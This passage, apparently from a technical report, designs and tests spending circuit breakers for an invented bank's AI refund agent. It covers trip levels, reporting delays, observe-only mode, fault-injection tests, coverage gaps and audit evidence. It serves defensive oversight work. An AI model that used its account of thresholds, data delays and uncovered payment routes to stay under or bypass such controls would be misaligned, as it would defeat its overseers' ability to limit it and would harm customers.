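Resetting the breaker should change the agent's authority without clearing its totals. If the bank cleared the daily total after the $3,800 incident and restored the agent the same day, the agent could pay another $12,000 in refunds before tripping the breaker and $3,000 more before the restriction took effect. Refunds for the day could reach $18,800, exceeding the $15,000 tolerance. If the total still included the $3,800, the breaker would trip after another $8,200, and refunds would stay within the tolerance.

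Manually resetting Fairvisor's breaker clears its state. This matters little when the breaker measures spending over about a minute, but a bank shouldn't clear daily or monthly totals this way.

Keeping the totals after an incident can cause false trips in long windows. If ordinary refunds total $240,000 over 30 days and the breaker trips at $260,000, a $15,000 incident would leave room for only $5,000 more. The risk manager could raise the trip level by $15,000 until the incident's refunds leave the window, which would keep the incident visible in the total.

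Eide and Holt let a recertified system start with a new baseline but keep the raw logs intact. This makes sense for judging the agent's quality, because the bank has replaced the faulty version. But the money that version lost is still gone, and customers are still waiting for corrections.

### Clearing the backlog

Requests will pile up if the bank is short of staff during the recovery. On the shadow day, employees receive 67 requests an hour. If five employees are available, they can decide only 50 an hour, so 170 requests are waiting after ten hours. About 100 of these qualify for refunds, which total $2,000.

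If the agent returned to normal authority and paid all the outstanding refunds at once, it would finish in under ten minutes. Together with the hour's usual $800, refunds would reach $2,800 and trip the breaker again. Temporarily raising the hourly limit would avoid this, but would let a badly repaired agent refund more before the breaker tripped.

Clearing the backlog during the approval stage is safer because a person sees each refund and the total, $1,000 an hour, stays well below the trip level. Three reviewers can comfortably handle about 50 refunds an hour. New requests account for 40 of these, which leaves room for ten from the backlog, so the backlog takes about ten hours to clear. A fourth reviewer would shorten the wait.

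The bank should first handle claims from customers facing an urgent bill, then those from customers who have waited longest. It also has to check for duplicates, since a customer who heard nothing may have complained again by phone. If each disputed fee has its own number, the payment system can match both complaints to the same claim and pay it only once.

### Why the agent needs a way back

Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect a trip to suspend their agent permanently will try to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. At the invented bank, the product team might ask for a higher trip level, spread the work over several agents or handle complaints quietly so that they are not counted. The incentive is easy to see, although Eide and Holt offer no data on how often this happens.

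They also give a statistical reason. If every bad reading lowers a system's authority and nothing can raise it again, measurement errors alone will eventually reduce its authority to almost nothing. The refund agent would lose a little authority each time a fee posted early or a data feed arrived late, even if every refund it made was correct.

If the process for restoring an agent's authority is too easy, the team might become less careful and treat an incident as a few days of inconvenience. The bank can guard against this by counting repeat incidents and requiring more evidence after each one before it restores authority. It should also compare what the agent saves with what its reviews and corrections cost. If the same fault returns after two repairs, or the agent is worth using only when nobody reviews its work, the bank may reasonably retire it.

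## Testing and auditing the breaker

On an ordinary day, a broken breaker looks the same as a working one because neither trips, so the invented bank has to trip its breaker on purpose. It can do this in four stages that move closer to real customers: replay past traffic, run the breaker live without letting it restrict anything, inject faults into a copy of the system, and rehearse a real trip and recovery.

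### How limits have failed

Khan's catalogue of budget overruns is a useful list of faults to test for. He searched public bug reports from 21 agent software projects and kept 110, including 63 confirmed overruns. In the largest group, with 27 reports, an agent kept retrying. In 22, the software didn't track or show costs properly. Twelve involved a limit that was missing or had stopped working without warning, and in six the software silently dropped options meant for the model provider. Two people who sorted the reports agreed only moderately, so these counts are rough.

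Khan also tested limits that operators rely on. Some agent software caps the number of steps an agent takes, and operators had used this cap in place of a spending limit. In one set of tests, agents under a step cap spent as much as 1,395% of the budget. Other tools tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. On a task designed to exceed the budget, all five existing setups overspent in all 30 runs, while a setup that checked before each call never did. The runs were nearly identical, so 30 of them provide little more evidence than one, but they show how each limit fails.

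Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weaker evidence against such limits than it seems, because people rarely file bug reports about limits that worked. The catalogue covers only selected failures in computing bills, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often its own breaker would fail.

### Replaying past traffic

To test the breaker, the bank can replay the year of records it used to estimate false trips, but it must enter each record when the breaker would have received it. If a refund paid at 10:00 reached the accounting system at 10:05, it enters at 10:05. Otherwise the replay leaves out the delay that causes the overshoot.

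The bank should also add faults to the old traffic it replays. A replay can test the slow fault, ten extra refunds an hour, in minutes, whereas a live test would take about ten days to reach the 30-day level of $260,000.

A replay of past activity can't show how customers would have reacted to the breaker. If the breaker had held back refunds one morning last March, some customers would have complained again that afternoon, but those complaints aren't in the data. The replay is therefore a good guide to the first trip of a day but not to what happens after it.

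### Running the breaker without letting it act

In observe-only mode, the breaker reads live traffic and records what it would have done. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal uses this mode in the gateway that connects its staff and software to AI models. The gateway controls which models people may use and how much they may spend. It doesn't control what agents do to customer accounts, and the paper doesn't measure how much overspending the limits prevented. The paper is useful here as an account of how to operate limits at scale, since more than 12,000 developers use the gateway.

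PayPal's gateway always tracks spending, and a separate switch controls whether it enforces limits. When PayPal pilots a new limit with a small group, it can set enforcement to off, shadow or authoritative. In shadow mode, the gateway evaluates each request and logs the result but blocks nothing.

Shadow mode can make a spending rule that often produces errors look harmless. If the gateway fails to evaluate a rule, it denies the request when enforcement is on but only logs the error in shadow mode. The invented bank should count every such error as a refund the gateway would have refused.

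The bank should run the breaker in observe-only mode for at least a month, so that the period includes a fee day. A month without a false trip is still consistent with an average rate as high as three a month, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The year-long replay gives better evidence on rare false trips, but observe-only mode is better for finding missing records and late data in the live system.

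### Forgotten caps and early warnings

PayPal enables new spending rules by default because "a cap someone forgot to enable silently does nothing". But an enabled rule blocks nothing while the enforcement switch is off, so the invented bank would have to check both settings.

A saved limit may also differ from the one in force. When a policy update fails to load, PayPal's gateway keeps using the last good version, so its management system reports the saved and enforced versions separately. If the bank lowered its daily limit from $15,000 to $12,000 and the update failed, a screen displaying only the saved value would show $12,000 while the payment system still allowed $15,000. After each change, the bank should read the limit back from the system that enforces it, then use the copy to attempt an action above that limit.

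PayPal typically emails users at 90% of an allowance and blocks them at 100%. For the refund agent's daily trip level of $12,000, a 90% warning would be set at $10,800. In a slow fault of $1,900 an hour, refunds take another 38 minutes to reach $12,000, which leaves time for someone to investigate. At the capped rate of $240 a minute, they take five minutes, and because the accounting data is five minutes old, refunds have already reached the trip level when the warning goes out. The warning would also go out on most fee days, when refunds average $11,600. It can alert staff to a busy day or a slow fault, but the breaker can't depend on anyone answering it.

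### Seven faults in a copy of the system

The copy should use the same breaker, reservation ledger and payment software as the live system, and simulate only the final transfer of money. At PayPal, a proxy silently discarded data it was not configured to accept, which left every field based on that data empty. Only a test of the whole chain with the real proxy revealed the fault.

For the first three tests below, the tester should switch off early triggers, such as the one for a jump in rate. Otherwise a trigger may slow the agent before it reaches the ceiling, and a broken ceiling could pass the test. The tester then repeats the tests with every trigger on.

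| Fault | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fast runaway | Lets the agent pay $20 refunds at its cap of 12 a minute | The agent reaches the hourly level of $2,000 after 8 minutes, and the restriction takes effect after 13, at about $3,200 |
| Slow runaway | Has the agent refund $1,900 an hour | The hourly level never trips, and the daily level takes effect after about 6 hours 24 minutes, at about $12,160 |
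| Small actions by several agents | Has four helpers each try to credit $1 to 12 new customers a minute | A shared cap holds them to 12 a minute together, and the restriction takes effect at about 800 customers, or 200 per helper |
| Bulk call | Sends one call that credits $1 to 5,000 accounts | The payment system counts 5,000 accounts and refuses the call before changing any |
| Simultaneous requests | Sends 100 requests for $50 with $60 of room left | The ledger accepts one and refuses 99 |
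| Delayed data | Freezes the accounting feed while the agent works at its cap | The breaker trips once its latest total is more than five minutes old, with about 60 refunds missing from that total |
| Unavailable ledger | Disconnects the ledger for half an hour | Lookups continue, about 20 refunds wait, and each goes out only once after the ledger returns |

The test with several helpers also checks whether they share one cap. If each had its own cap, together they would credit 48 customers a minute and reach about 980 customers before the restriction took effect, more than the 800 that staff can correct in a day.

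The bank should test simultaneous requests against a nearly exhausted limit. Khan's faulty budget code overspent only when the agents' combined costs exceeded the budget, so it would have passed a test with more budget remaining. The bank should also repeat the test several hundred times, because the fault depends on timing. Even 300 clean runs can't rule out a fault that occurs in 1% of runs.

A failed test may mean the trip level is wrong. If the restriction in the fast runaway test takes effect after 16 minutes instead of 13, the real delay is eight minutes. At the cap and the $50 maximum, the overshoot can reach $4,800. The bank must shorten the delay or lower its daily trip level from $12,000 to $10,200.

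A breaker that refused every refund would pass several of these tests, so the set also needs cases in which it should do nothing. These could include an ordinary fee day with the hourly level at $2,600 and the approved job to refund a $10 fee to 3,000 customers. The tester can also add an account to that job that isn't on the approved list and confirm that its refund counts toward the ordinary limits.

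### Rehearsing a real trip

The copy can't show whether the person on duty answers the phone or whether reviewers can open the queue. To find out, the bank can trip the live breaker on a quiet day by temporarily lowering the hourly level to $400.

The refund total starts at zero in the morning, and ordinary refunds bring it to $400 in about half an hour. Five minutes later, the breaker lowers the refund limit to $25 and the rate to one a minute. Employees deliberately leave the alert unanswered for 30 minutes, and the breaker should then move the agent to the approval level. Three reviewers take over, and the bank measures how long customers wait.

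Next, employees practice the recovery. They copy the logs, match pending reservations to actual payments and list every customer whose refund went through during the rehearsal. They shouldn't change the agent's software, since Knight Capital's staff spread a fault by trying to fix it before they understood it. The risk manager can restore normal authority the same day because the cause is known, but must keep the day's totals. The $400 level must expire automatically at a set time, because FINRA found brokers that never reset temporary limits.

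The rehearsal will delay some real refunds. The bank can reduce the harm by starting with a small group of customers, as PayPal does when it pilots new limits, and by letting urgent claims skip the queue. A later rehearsal should be unannounced and fall on a day when the risk manager is away.

The bank needs to repeat the relevant tests when it changes a limit, a data feed, a tool or the model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns in its final guidance on AI that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

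### Six measures to report

| Measure | How the bank calculates it |
|---|---|
| Impact before restriction | Money, customers and records the agent affects between the start of the fault and the restriction |
| Overshoot | The part of that impact that comes after the total crosses the trip level |
| False trips | Trips per year in which nothing was wrong, with fee days listed separately |
| Legitimate work refused | Number and value of valid refunds the breaker refuses or delays, with the longest wait |
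| Time to restore | Time from the restriction until customers have service again, and until the agent regains normal authority |
| Coverage | Share of the agent's actions in the bank's books that also went through the breaker |

In the fast runaway, the impact is $3,200 across 160 customers, including an overshoot of $1,200 and 60 customers. The bank should also report the worst case of $5,000, in which every refund is $50.

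The two restoration times can differ greatly. Reviewers may start serving customers within an hour of a trip, but after a real fault the staged return takes at least 11 days.

Every other measure depends on coverage. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that even a formally correct policy protects a system only if the system intercepts each action before it takes effect and supplies the policy with accurate facts.

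To measure coverage, the bank starts from its accounting books, because the breaker has no record of actions that bypassed it. Suppose the books show 12,000 refunds by the agent in 30 days, and 11,940 have a matching reservation. Coverage is 99.5%, but the bank should still trace the other 60. If they went through a payment route without a breaker, nothing limits how many refunds a faulty agent could send that way.

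Some entries may be missing because of a recording fault. PayPal's gateway first sent usage records through an in-memory queue, which lost records when it filled up, when a server shut down or when a user disconnected early. PayPal moved the records to the log that its proxy writes for every request, which limited the loss in a crash to a few seconds of data. A breaker that relied on the original queue could have undercounted during a burst, when an accurate total matters most.

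### Why lower spending isn't enough

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) tested a spending policy for agents that pay for access to data. Each request cost $10, and the policy allowed at most $10 per request and $100 a day. The experiment simulated payments using a design based on India's instant-payment system. It compared free access, payment without a policy and payment with one across six scenarios, including ordinary use, reused payment tokens and invalid tokens.

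With the policy, spending fell 27.3%, from $550 to $400, and Uddin and colleagues report that 52.8% of legitimate requests succeeded. Both figures look less useful when the results are broken down by scenario.

| Scenario | Spending without the policy | Spending with the policy | Requests that succeeded with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 | 67% |
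| Reused token | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Invalid token | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Token expiry | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| Repeated payment request | $50 | $50 | 100% |

Two-thirds of the $150 saving came from refusing half the requests in the normal scenario. The requests in that scenario totaled more money than those in the scenario labeled overspending. The policy accepted the first ten requests and refused the rest, whatever their value to the user.

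The 52.8% is the plain average of the six success rates, including those for the two attack scenarios, where zero is the right result. About 60 of the 130 requests succeeded (46%), or 60 of 90 (67%) without the two attack scenarios. None of these percentages measures how well the policy distinguishes good requests from bad ones.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a daily cap can hold and that the system can reject reused and invalid tokens. It ran on one machine with a simple database, so it provides little evidence about how the system handles many simultaneous requests across several servers.

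The refund agent shows why spending is a poor measure of a breaker's decisions. Suppose a faulty agent proposes 40 valid refunds and 120 wrong ones, each for $20. One breaker stops after 80 refunds, of which 20 are valid and 60 wrong. Another also allows 80, but these include all 40 valid refunds and only 40 wrong ones. Both cut spending from $3,200 to $1,600, but the first refuses 20 valid refunds and pays $400 more in wrong ones. A breaker that blocked every refund would save the most money while refusing all 40 valid ones. The bank should therefore report wrong refunds paid and valid refunds refused as separate figures.

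### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor needs evidence that the breaker covers the agent's actions, that its limits are in force and that it has worked when tested. At the invented bank, the auditor should ask for:

- a list of every route by which the agent can change an account, with coverage calculated from the accounting books
- the limits read from the running system, including which ones can block, who approved them and when temporary ones end
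- the results and raw logs of every test, including failures, with the software and model versions tested
- a record of each real trip, with the totals at the trip and at the restriction, the person who restored authority and the evidence that person used
- the full history of several refunds that the auditor selects from the books

The auditor should also choose a test and watch the bank run it. PayPal's controls are a useful standard for the approval records. Its system forbids administrators from approving their own requests and saves each policy change together with an entry in an append-only log. An approval can also be tied to the exact change the approver reviewed, so that the system detects any later edit.

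Much of this evidence also appears in JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to an FSB consultation of the same name. The bank recommends keeping enough records to reconstruct who authorized an agent's important actions, within what scope, and how that authority changed. It also recommends reviewing patterns of approvals and overrides, partly to detect employees who approve everything.

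JPMorgan Chase goes beyond the seven faults above and wants firms to assess whether an agent can recognize that a service it depends on is failing, avoid making errors worse by retrying, and hand the work to a person. The refund bank could test this by having the payment system return errors for ten minutes. The agent should make a few attempts under the same refund number, then pass the case to an employee.

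JPMorgan Chase also recommends that firms be able to halt, suspend or constrain an agent. It says that if agents come to support critical services, controls may include defined thresholds for pausing them. Its consultation response gives no values for these thresholds, no test results and no limit on the total money moved or customers affected. Such responses wouldn't normally include these details, so the bank may have them. The bank says it is still building its framework, and it asks regulators not to require the same controls for every agent.

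It adds that a bank using another company's agent may depend on that company for information and technical controls. The invented bank's contract should therefore guarantee access to the agent's logs and model version. Without that access, the bank may be unable to give its auditor the third item on the list.

The FSB's guidance doesn't specify what the totals should be either. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the June draft was non-binding and suggested human approval for transactions above certain thresholds. Every refund in the faulty hour could have fallen below such a threshold. In the final version, published on October 15, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The invented bank could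 use its running totals as such triggers, and the auditor could then check them against the $15,000 tolerance.
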